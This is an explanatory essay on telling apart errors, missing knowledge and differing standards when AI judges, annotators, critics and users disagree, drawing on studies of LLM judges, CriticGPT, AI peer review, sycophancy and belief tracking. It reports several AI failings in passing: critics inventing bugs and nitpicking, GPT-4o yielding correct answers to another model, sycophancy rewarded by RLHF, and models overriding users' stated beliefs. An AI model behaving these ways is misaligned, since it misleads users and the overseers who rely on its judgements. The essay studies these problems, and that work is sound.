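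In the test with 600 comments, the researchers used the states to flag comments on which people disagreed strongly, and scored 0.548 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Flagging comments only by how much the reasons differed scored 0.503, and flagging at random scored 0.401. In the later test, Wawer and Chudziak measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a highly disputed comment above a less disputed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for vote entropy, which measures only how evenly the five votes were split. A classifier trained on examples of human disagreement scored 0.73.

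The method therefore predicts human disagreement somewhat better than votes do, but this doesn't show that it finds the cause. The two disagreement states have opposite remedies, yet in the first test people disagreed almost equally about the comments in each (0.782 and 0.751). The gap was larger in the second test, but still small compared with the gap between agreement and disagreement. Neither test checked whether extra context resolved the divergent cases or whether the convergent ones depended on values.

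The rule for convergent agreement also looks risky, because five copies that give the same reasons for the same decision may share a blind spot. People disagreed far more about comments with convergent agreement than about those with divergent agreement, yet the system accepts its own decision on both. These figures are uncertain, since only 24 comments in the first test and 41 in the second had convergent agreement.

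One comment in the second test complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The copies noticed the same features, including the degrading language and the political context. Those focused on harm and community norms wanted to remove the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law wanted to keep it. The method classed this as convergent disagreement, and it looks like a conflict of values, but missing context could also explain it. The comment doesn't say who "these people" are, and nobody had seen the conversation it came from. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't determine which explanation is correct, although elsewhere they call convergent disagreement "the signature of irreducible value pluralism".

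Similar wording can also hide a missing fact. Two doctors' notes about a patient might be almost identical except that one mentions an allergy, and software could rate their reasons as very similar. Conversely, people whose values differ deeply often give very different reasons. In Fogelin's example of affirmative action quotas, one side talks about what individuals deserve and the other about what society owes to a group. The system would probably class this as divergent disagreement and look for more context, which wouldn't help.

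The copies' disagreement also came largely from their instructions. When all five had the same instructions, the method lost its advantage over measuring how different the reasons were. An overseer can use the four states to decide which disputes to look at first, but should then read the reasons and ask what would change each side's answer.

Reading judges' reasons is useful even when the judges agree. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that whether two annotators used the same kind of reasoning was a better guide to how similar their explanations were than whether they chose the same label.

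### When the rules don't settle the answer

Judges can agree about every fact and still differ because nobody has told them which standard to apply. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, ran a mock Thai bar exam. Three qualified examiners each gave the same 15 essay answers a mark out of ten, using the official grading rules and a model answer.

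Three answers to a question about company law reached the right conclusion but didn't cite a decisive section, which protects people who deal with a company in good faith. All three examiners agreed that the conclusion was right and the citation was missing. One gave the answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The rules allow a correct answer at most 1 point if its reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is good, but they don't specify which applies when a decisive citation is missing.

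The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.36 across all 15 answers, but 0.75 on the ten answers to the other two questions. The strict examiner wasn't especially harsh in general, averaging 5.5 on the 12 undisputed answers, compared with about 6.3 and 6.1 for the other two examiners. Most of the disagreement came from one gap in the rules, but an overseer who saw only the overall figure might have blamed careless marking.

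More information about the candidates' answers would not have settled the disagreement, and nothing suggests that the examiners had different values. The people responsible for the exam could settle it by deciding how many marks to deduct for a missing citation. Until they do, averaging the marks would be misleading. One answer received marks of 1, 7 and 8, which average about 5.3. That falls in the range for "acceptable" reasoning, which none of the examiners had chosen.

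AI judges hardly revealed the problem. Of 26 models that marked the same answers, 22 marked the disputed ones much as the two lenient examiners did, and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and only on two of the three disputed answers. The three models the researchers studied most closely had an alpha of 0.77, so an overseer who relied on them would have thought the standard was clear.

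Using more capable models didn't solve this. Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and none applied the strict reading when marking it, however high its own score. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that choosing an AI judge because it agrees with most human examiners will tend to exclude any judge that takes the minority view. But their evidence comes from only three disputed answers and one strict examiner, so other exams may show a different pattern.

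Combining human ratings can also make AI judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of ratings for software tasks. In one, six people rated the notes that programmers write to describe changes to code. Their ratings differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4 for nearly half of the notes. Researchers often replace such ratings with the median and treat it as the correct answer.

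On items chosen because human raters disagreed, an AI judge can seem to match the raters' median better than the raters match one another, because this selection makes the raters look inconsistent. To check this, He and colleagues treated one human rater as the judge and used only the other raters to pick the disputed items. When judging the content of code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage as the AI judge. An overseer should therefore compare an AI judge with a person whose ratings were not used to select the items.

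### Asking people to reconsider their labels

People who label data for AI training disagree for all of these reasons. *Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate many errors from valid variation. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and said whether the second statement in each pair was true, false or neither, assuming the first was true. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence to explain each choice, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label.

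The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation in a second round. In one example, the first statement is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the first statement gives no maximum price. A third chose "false" because the first statement mentions 5 or 6 cents rather than $5, and a fourth chose "true". The third and fourth annotators rejected their own explanations in the second round, leaving "neither" as the only valid label.

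The annotators chose 878 labels, counting each label once per pair, and 129 of these (about 15 percent) turned out to be errors. Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected on a second look raised agreement, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. But each pair still had 1.5 different labels on average, so much of the variation remained. Keeping only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted raised agreement to 0.69, but some of that increase was inevitable because this rule removes unpopular labels whether or not they are wrong.

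The second round resembles sharing evidence in a debate, because each annotator reads the others' reasons before reconsidering. An annotator who then gives up a label has probably noticed a slip or learned a step of reasoning. But the test depends on people's willingness to admit mistakes. This definition doesn't count an error when someone stubbornly defends a bad explanation, but does count one when someone backs down too quickly. In the preprint example, two other annotators still accepted the explanation for "false" even though the annotator who wrote it had rejected it.

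Two rounds of human work are expensive, so Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had language models write and check the explanations instead. Removing the errors that AI had found improved the results of models trained on the data more than removing those that people had found. They judged the results by how well the trained models predicted the spread of human labels, which doesn't show that every removed label was wrong.

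In the same experiment, three of the four models gave reasons for all three possible labels on essentially every pair, whereas people had given reasons for an average of 1.76. A plausible explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that an answer is defensible. The models were more critical when they saw all their explanations for a pair together. The average validity score from Llama-70B fell from 0.85 to 0.65. So an overseer should have a model compare the cases for rival answers before the model decides whether each answer is reasonable.

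### Tracing where the variation comes from

An annotator may stand by a label after a second look out of personal habit rather than a considered view of the item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods that psychologists and survey researchers use to separate the sources of variation in people's answers. Its framework has four such sources, which show up differently when several people label the same items more than once.

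| Source | Example | What repeated labels would show |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk | Most people struggle with the same item |
| Annotator tendency | Someone without medical training keeps mislabelling health claims | One person differs from the others across many items |
| Situational noise | A tired annotator says that Venus is farther from the Sun than Earth, after getting it right earlier | The same person gives different answers at different times |
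| Interpretation | One person finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not | Each person gives the same answer every time and stands by it |

The remedy for disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. An overseer can rewrite an unclear item, train an annotator who lacks knowledge, or ask a tired one again later. Only differences in interpretation look like reasonable disagreement, and if two people consistently interpret an item differently, it may be best to keep both labels.

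Chew and colleagues tested the framework on the VariErr data by modelling how likely one annotator was to accept another's explanation:

log-odds of acceptance = α + authorᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ

Here α is a baseline, and the next three terms account for the explanation's author, the judge's strictness and the item's difficulty. The last term captures whether judge k accepts author i's reasoning more or less often than the other terms predict. Annotators are probably aiming at one shared answer if difficulty explains most of the variation, but they may be applying different standards if most of it comes from authors, judges and their pairings.

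The effects varied most between judges (standard deviation 1.08), then between items (0.97), pairs (0.48) and authors (0.13). Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretation describes the task better than a single shared truth. A mixture of the two seems to fit the figures at least as well, because items varied about twice as much as pairs, and a judge can be stricter than others without having a different interpretation. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found that the four annotators used the three labels in different proportions. With so few people, one person's habits can have a large effect.

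A stable pattern doesn't show that both sides are reasonable either. As Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two annotators may keep agreeing because they use the same faulty shortcut or had the same training. Specialists may agree with one another and disagree with novices because the specialists know more. Suppose two nurses consistently label a claim about drug doses as false, and two annotators without medical training consistently label it as true. The overseer can show the second pair the dosing guidelines and ask them to label similar claims. If they then agree with the nurses, their earlier consistent labels came from missing knowledge.

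## Sorting a critic's objections

Unlike an annotator, who may label a claim "false" without explaining why, a critic points to a particular fault, so an overseer can check whether it exists. The fault may be real, in which case the author made a slip or lacked knowledge. The critic may instead lack knowledge, for example because it never read the appendix that answers its question. Or the author and critic may agree about what the work contains but judge it by different standards.

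### Four steps

An overseer can sort most objections as follows:

1. Locate the passage. The critic quotes the line it objects to. If it says that something is missing, the overseer searches the whole work, including appendices and separate files.
2. Restate the objection as a claim that someone can check. "The evaluation is weak" might become "the paper never compares its method with the usual one".
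3. Name the evidence that would withdraw the objection, and look for it. Here, a table comparing the two methods would do. If the paper has one, the critic was missing knowledge.
4. Mark what remains as preference. If the claim is true, ask what goes wrong if the author changes nothing. A wrong result, an unsupported conclusion or a broken rule makes it an error. If critic and author agree about the consequences but not about whether the work needs changing, they have different standards.

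The critic should name the evidence that would settle its objection before anyone looks for it. Otherwise, it can later claim that it meant something else. That evidence should then determine whether the objection holds, even if the critic backs down, because models can give up correct positions as readily as wrong ones.

If nobody can get the evidence yet, the objection is still an open question of fact, so the overseer shouldn't file it under preference.

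### Three objections to one program

An example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows how the steps work. A user asks for a program that opens only files inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's full path starts with the folder's path. A critic replies that links or similarly named folders could defeat this check.

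Suppose a critic reviewing this program makes three objections, and the overseer can run the program and read the server's settings.

| Objection | Checkable claim | What would withdraw it | What the overseer finds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The check lets in files from other folders | The program will open /safedir_old/passwords.txt | A test in which the program refuses that file | The program opens it, because the path starts with "/safedir" | Real error |
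| A user could add a link that leads out of the folder | Users can create links in /safedir | Settings that stop users from adding anything | Users can't add anything, and the folder contains no links | Critic was missing knowledge |
| The program should use Python's newer library for handling paths | The older library gives wrong results, or the project requires the newer one | Correct results from the older library, and no such requirement | Both libraries work, and the project has no rule | Preference |

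The objection about links was sensible given what the critic had seen, since the settings weren't in the program. After reading the settings, the critic might say that the program should guard against links anyway, in case someone changes them. That is a new objection, about whether the precaution is worth the extra code, and informed programmers could disagree about it.

The objection about libraries would point to an error if the project's style guide required the newer one. The author would then be missing knowledge of the rules, even though the program runs just as well with either library.

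### Early critique models

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained some of the first models to write critiques for human evaluators, mainly critiques of summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game setting, and the story does end by naming the king as "Minecraft Steve".

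People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50 percent more often in summaries that someone had written to mislead. But the model had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, and a critic who must always find a fault is likely to invent some. The researchers therefore trained the model separately to judge whether a critique named a legitimate shortcoming.

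Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, largely on code into which people had inserted bugs. For code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred critiques by models to critiques by people 63 percent of the time. The people missed some bugs because they didn't know particular Python libraries, so the critic could help a judge by spotting errors that the judge couldn't.

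CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did. People who edited its critiques made these mistakes less often than the model alone, but more often than people working without it. Longer critiques were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to include a false or trivial claim. Suppose one critic makes four objections, three of them sound, while another makes 12, six of them sound. The second critic catches twice as many errors but gives the overseer six bad objections to reject instead of one. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between catching bugs and avoiding bad objections would be best for training.

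They also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers working without critiques gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 percent of the time. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. In the other 76 percent of cases, the objection was presumably minor or mistaken, or the reviewer failed to recognize that it was serious.

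### Feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

Peer review, in which researchers criticise a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it, has since become the best-documented case. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each selected review alongside the paper, then privately advised the reviewer about vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the advice.

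One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2-7B and asked whether that answered the question. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. The reviewer had lacked a fact, and learning it led to a narrower question the authors could answer.

Another reviewer had objected that three theorems relied on what is "considered a strong assumption". After the system prompted the reviewer to explain why that was a problem here, the revised review acknowledged that the paper explained when the assumption holds, cited earlier work that did not use it, and asked what made the proof hard to extend. The authors could now check the objection, which could have seemed a matter of taste, against the earlier papers.

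Reviewers revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4 percent of those in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. Those 100 reviews came from people who had followed most of the advice, so the typical improvement was probably smaller. Papers whose reviewers received feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

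The system rarely flagged misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. This protected reviewers from false corrections but probably left many real misunderstandings uncorrected. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI can help people make their objections specific enough to check than that AI can supply the facts they lack.

### Correct, significant and supported

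In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how many objections were sound by asking 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. For each criticism, a scientist judged whether it was correct, then whether it was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The table shows the averages per paper.

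| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. They could make at most five criticisms of each paper, which may have kept them from listing trivial ones. Most of their incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerating minor issues. More information might have corrected a reviewer who didn't know the methods, but one who exaggerates minor issues needs a different standard for judging how much an issue matters.

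When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed about its correctness 85.8 percent of the time and about its significance 59.9 percent of the time. The gap is partly an artefact, although it fits the idea that facts are easier to agree on than standards. Significance had three possible ratings and correctness only two, and since most criticisms were correct, two scientists would often agree on correctness by chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was about the same for both (0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance).

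Not everyone checks criticisms this closely. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they constructed. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the study used ChatGPT as a judge, and that the former editors it also consulted had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. Someone who hasn't read a paper closely can tell whether an objection is clear and polite, but not whether the paper already answers it.

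### When the standard changes with the model

AI critics can differ widely in how strict they are. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 percent of the articles, and another did so for all 200. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each article, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0 to 60.5 percent. The planted flaws test what a critic can find, while its recommendations also depend on the standard it applies. Publication doesn't prove that an article needed no more work.

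A new version of the same model can also apply a different standard. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Opus 5.5, released in September. On 183 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027, the share of papers the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points. Yet the two versions ranked a separate set of 57 papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73.

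The newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one. Another model checked the weaknesses listed for 30 of the papers and found that the text supported 83 percent of the newer version's and 87 percent of the older version's. The text contradicted 5 percent of the newer version's and 8 percent of the older version's. More frequent misreading therefore doesn't explain why the newer version rejected more papers. It may have noticed more faults or had a lower threshold for reporting small ones. A longer list of objections from the newer version doesn't show that a paper is worse.

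### What eight models left out

An overseer can sort only the objections that a critic makes. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) looked for objections that AI reviewers leave out by comparing eight models' reviews with human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight models missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. The models' scoring errors were also two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

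A model might leave out a weakness that a human reviewer raised because the model failed to detect it, the model rated it too minor to mention, or the reviewer was wrong. Hamroun's tests with planted flaws suggest that models do miss real errors. But different standards probably matter too, since *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that human reviewers criticised papers for lack of novelty more heavily than models did. In Kim and colleagues' study, about a fifth of the lowest-rated human reviewers' criticisms were incorrect, so a good reviewer should have left those out.

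Kim and colleagues also found that three AI reviewers together criticised the same part of the paper as 83.0 percent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3 percent of cases. They often criticised the same part for a different reason. One human reviewer raised only 25.8 percent of another's criticisms, about the same share as a single AI reviewer did.

Reviewers may omit some points because of where they look in a paper. According to *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026), people draw a larger share of their criticisms from the first five pages than models do, while models' criticisms peak deep in the appendix.

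Wei and colleagues' design can't separate these explanations. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out that the study measures agreement with recorded human judgements rather than truth, and that its main measure of omissions gives no credit for concerns that only the models raised. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including highlighting the missed weaknesses, but none both made the models' judgements independent and improved the panel's scores. This result doesn't reveal the cause either, since a model could disregard a highlighted weakness because it didn't understand it or because it judged it unimportant.

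The difference between AI and human reviews can still affect decisions. Newsroom America reports that nine AI systems, acting as the official who decides on a paper, all disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8 percent when they read human reviews.

A follow-up could ask experts which of the omitted weaknesses are real, then show each one to the model with the relevant passage. The model would say whether the weakness exists and how much it matters:

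- If it still denies a real weakness, it is probably missing a step of reasoning.
- If it accepts the weakness but calls it minor, it is applying a different standard.
- If it calls the weakness serious, it probably overlooked it before. It may also have recognised the flaw without mentioning it, since Saunders and colleagues found signs that models have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques.

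The researchers would need to mix in some false weaknesses, to catch models that agree with whatever they read.

Planting errors in papers would save the experts some work, but only on part of the task. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of AI models decided whether each review had caught a planted error, and a human annotator who checked one paper agreed with 127 of 132 decisions. The panel was less reliable at deciding whether a reviewer's other objections were false alarms.

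### Dismissing an error as opinion

Authors can also make the reverse error and treat a sound objection as a matter of opinion. The file program's author might reply that checking how a path begins is just a different style from the critic's. That sounds like the dispute over libraries, but the program opens a file it should refuse.

Authors have a reason to make this mistake, because accepting an objection usually means more work. Li concedes that authors who compare reviews may favour the one that requires less work. Long lists of minor objections also make it easier to dismiss the serious ones. Authors at another conference, AAAI-26, ranked nitpicking among the top three weaknesses of AI reviews, and Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points about a single paper. But an author who ignored every objection that only an AI had raised would miss many valid ones. The scientists in Kim and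 colleagues' study judged 81.8 percent of such objections correct, and 48.1 percent correct, significant and well supported.

The complaint that a paper is "not novel" is especially easy to dismiss, because people disagree about how original a paper has to be. It can also mean that someone else has already published the method. If the reviewer names the earlier paper, the author can check whether the methods match. They may still have different standards for how much a small improvement on that method is worth.

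A good score doesn't show that an objection is minor. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed numbers in papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. AI reviewers quoted the altered numbers but barely lowered their scores. An author going by a favourable score alone might dismiss a remark about a number as a quibble, when that number could affect the paper's conclusion.

Harsh wording can also make a factual objection sound like a matter of taste. To test the effect of wording, Guo had another model rate papers from the critiques alone. Its acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5's critiques than with Opus 4.6's. When the critiques were rewritten to remove evaluative language but keep every technical point, the difference was still 24 points, so most of the effect came from the content. An overseer can have critiques rewritten in a similar way before authors reply to them.

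An author who calls an objection a preference should also have to say what evidence would show that the objection identifies a real error. For the file program, that evidence would be a test in which the program opens a file outside the folder. If the author can't think of any, the overseer can ask the critic for a test case and run it.

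## When a user disagrees with an assistant

When a user objects to something an assistant has said, there is usually no overseer to test why they disagree. The assistant has to work that out itself, even though it may be the one that is wrong. It has read far more than the user, but its training data stop at some date and contain almost nothing about the user's life, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is missing knowledge.

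### Four conversations

Suppose a user with a cold asks how to get antibiotics. The assistant replies that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The user says antibiotics do work on colds. The assistant asks why the user thinks so instead of repeating itself, and learns that a doctor prescribed antibiotics last winter and the cold was gone within a week. The assistant can then explain that most colds clear up in about a week anyway, and that the doctor may have suspected a bacterial infection. The user didn't know how long colds usually last, and the assistant couldn't have guessed that from the first message.

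Another user asks for help with a letter to the mayor. The assistant addresses it to Mayor Chen, and the user says Lopez won the election last month. The assistant's training data may be older than the election, so it has no good reason to insist. It searches, finds the official result, changes the name and says its information was out of date. If it can't search, it should use the user's version and mention that it couldn't confirm the name.

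Some facts are known only to the user, so the assistant can't look them up. For example, a man might say his doctor told him to take twice the dose printed on the packet. Doctors sometimes prescribe more than the packet recommends, so the assistant shouldn't tell him he is wrong. But he may have misheard, and the mistake could be dangerous. The assistant can ask which drug it is and what the doctor wrote down, and suggest that he call the pharmacist before the next dose. If he had said that his cat dislikes fish, the assistant could have believed him, because a mistake would do little harm.

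Finally, suppose a woman has two job offers, and the assistant recommends the one that pays $8,000 more. She says she prefers the other because the better-paid job would add an hour to her commute and she wants to have dinner with her children. The assistant already knew about the commute. She has now told it how much her evenings matter to her, which she knows better than it does. The assistant should help her accept the job she prefers or, if she is still unsure, set out what she would gain and lose with each.

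The assistant is right to give way here because her preference is evidence about which job suits her, though not about anything else. If she also said the longer commute would add only ten minutes, and the map showed an hour, the assistant should accept how much she values her evenings but still tell her what the map shows.

### Giving way too easily, or not at all

Sycophancy means agreeing with or yielding to a user without new evidence or a new argument. The assistant would have been sycophantic if the user with the cold had only asked "Are you sure?" and it had then said that antibiotics might help after all. RLHF can encourage sycophancy because people may give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Similarly, in Disagreement Resolution, GPT-4o abandoned correct answers and yielded to another model.

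An assistant can also commit the opposite fault and refuse a true update, for example by insisting that Chen is still mayor after the user has supplied the official result. Training a model only to resist pressure could make this fault worse, so it makes sense to measure both faults together. Suppose testers collect disagreements in which either the user or the assistant is right, and count how often two assistants change their answers.

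| Assistant | Changes its answer when the user is wrong | Changes its answer when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 20% |

A tester who looked only at sycophancy would choose B. But which assistant ends up with more correct answers depends on how often its users are right:

accuracy after the disagreement = r × u + (1 − r) × (1 − y)

Here r is the share of disagreements in which the user is right, u is how often the assistant accepts a true correction, and y is how often it yields to a false one. If users are right in 50 percent of disagreements, assistant A is correct in 65 percent of cases and assistant B in 57.5 percent. If users are right in 20 percent, A is correct in 50 percent of cases and B in 80 percent. A does better whenever users are right in more than 44 percent of disagreements.

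So an assistant should yield more readily on some subjects than others. Users are usually right about what their own doctor told them, and less often right when they dispute a well-known result in arithmetic. An assistant that checks the claim can do better than A or B because it doesn't have to rely on how often users are right in general.

These rates also combine users who offer evidence with users who merely insist. A more informative test would run the same disagreement in four versions, in which the user only repeats the claim, repeats it and says they are getting annoyed, cites a source that supports it, or cites a source that looks relevant but doesn't support it. Only the supporting source is a good reason to change a correct reading of the older evidence. An assistant might also notice its own mistake after a bare "Are you sure?", so testers should ask why it changed its mind and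 not count the change as giving in if it can name the faulty step.

### Confirming a belief without sharing it

An assistant can't correct a belief properly if it loses track of what the user believes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. The final version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. It evaluates 24 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks.

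In the best-known task, a user states a belief and asks about it, for example "I believe that antibiotics cure colds. Do I believe that antibiotics cure colds?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not the belief is true, because the question is about what the user believes. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 percent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 percent on true beliefs to 14.4 percent on false ones.

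In the earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine*, models scored 80.7 percent on tasks about what a third person believes and 54.4 percent on tasks about what the user believes. They may be more likely to correct the user than someone who isn't there.

The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that models may not reliably acknowledge that a user holds a false belief. In many cases they answer "no" because they have detected that the belief is false. Some reports of the study have misdescribed this failure. A headline from Science Media Centre Spain, for example, suggests that models don't detect the mistake.

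A retest from August 2026 supports this explanation. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave the same task to ten models, using 500 true and 500 false statements and 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was 28 points higher for true statements than for false ones with "I believe", and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points higher for false statements. A user who doubts a false statement is right, so it looks as though models tend to confirm whichever attitude fits the facts.

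Users' stated confidence also mattered, but only at the extreme. When users said they were 0 to 80 percent confident, the five largest models correctly confirmed it at least 73 percent of the time, and usually more than 90. When users said they were 100 percent confident of something false, accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model. The models were more likely to contradict the most confident users, whereas a sycophantic model would presumably have gone along with them.

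Nguyen and Salim then examined a sample of the models' written reasoning. In about 43 percent of it, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. On false statements, models answered correctly only 25.1 percent of the time when they did this, compared with 75.8 percent when they did not. To test whether the checking caused the errors, they added an instruction to the question. The table gives accuracy on false statements for the phrases "I believe", "I think", "I suppose" and "I am certain", averaged over the ten models.

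| Instruction | Accuracy on false statements |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the facts | 37.2% |
| The model may check the facts | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the facts | 80.7% |

So the models could mostly do the task, but often answered a different question from the one the user asked. When the researchers reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the disputed statement as it answered, its accuracy about users' beliefs rose from 73.9 to 82.4 percent, while its accuracy about whether the statements were true barely changed. The same change had little or mixed effect on the other nine models. All ten have openly available weights, and none is among today's strongest, so current assistants may do better.

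Forbidding fact-checks would be a poor remedy for an ordinary assistant, because it would also stop useful corrections. Nguyen and Salim point out that someone could give such an instruction in order to stop them. The instruction suits a note-taking tool, whose user may want an accurate record of what everyone at a meeting believed. In most conversations, the assistant can show that it understands what the user believes and also disagree. For example, it can tell the user with the cold, "You think antibiotics helped last winter, but the cold would probably have cleared up by then anyway."

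A person can believe something false but can't know it, so a user who says "I know that Lopez won" is claiming to be right as well as sure. According to *Belief in the Machine*, models lack a firm grasp of this difference between believing and knowing. The assistant should treat "I know" as a sign of confidence and still look for evidence.

### When the search results disagree

Looking something up doesn't always settle a disagreement, because the sources may conflict. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right reply depends on why the sources conflict. They collected 458 questions, with about nine search results for each, and divided the questions into five types. Two annotators labelled each question independently, then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

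| Type | Example | What a good reply does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the *Titanic* set sail? | Answers directly, without inventing doubts | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combines the answers, since it depends on the city | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describes the debate neutrally | 115 |
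| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Gives the latest figure, and may mention older ones | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the source that is wrong | 5 |

The annotators distinguished complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once. For example, King Fahd airport in Saudi Arabia is the largest in the world by area, while Atlanta's handles the most passengers. If a user says the biggest airport is in Atlanta and the assistant says it is in Saudi Arabia, they disagree only about what "biggest" means, and a good reply gives both measures.

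Short extracts from search results can seem to conflict when the full pages do not. Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came" and got extracts with dates that included 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a car. An assistant should therefore open the pages before telling a user that the sources disagree.

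Models were only moderately good at naming the type of conflict. Given the definitions and an example or two of each, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 65.3 percent of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 59.2 percent and Qwen 2.5 72B 53.1 percent. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35 percent. Cattan and colleagues did not report how accurately the models labelled each type, and a figure for misinformation would be unreliable because there were only five cases. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be better.

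For each type, the researchers reported how often the best-performing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, replied in the right way. Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the replies, so it was in effect grading its own, though its judgments matched people's on 89 percent of a sample.

| Type | Ordinary instructions | Model names the type first | Model is told the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
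| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

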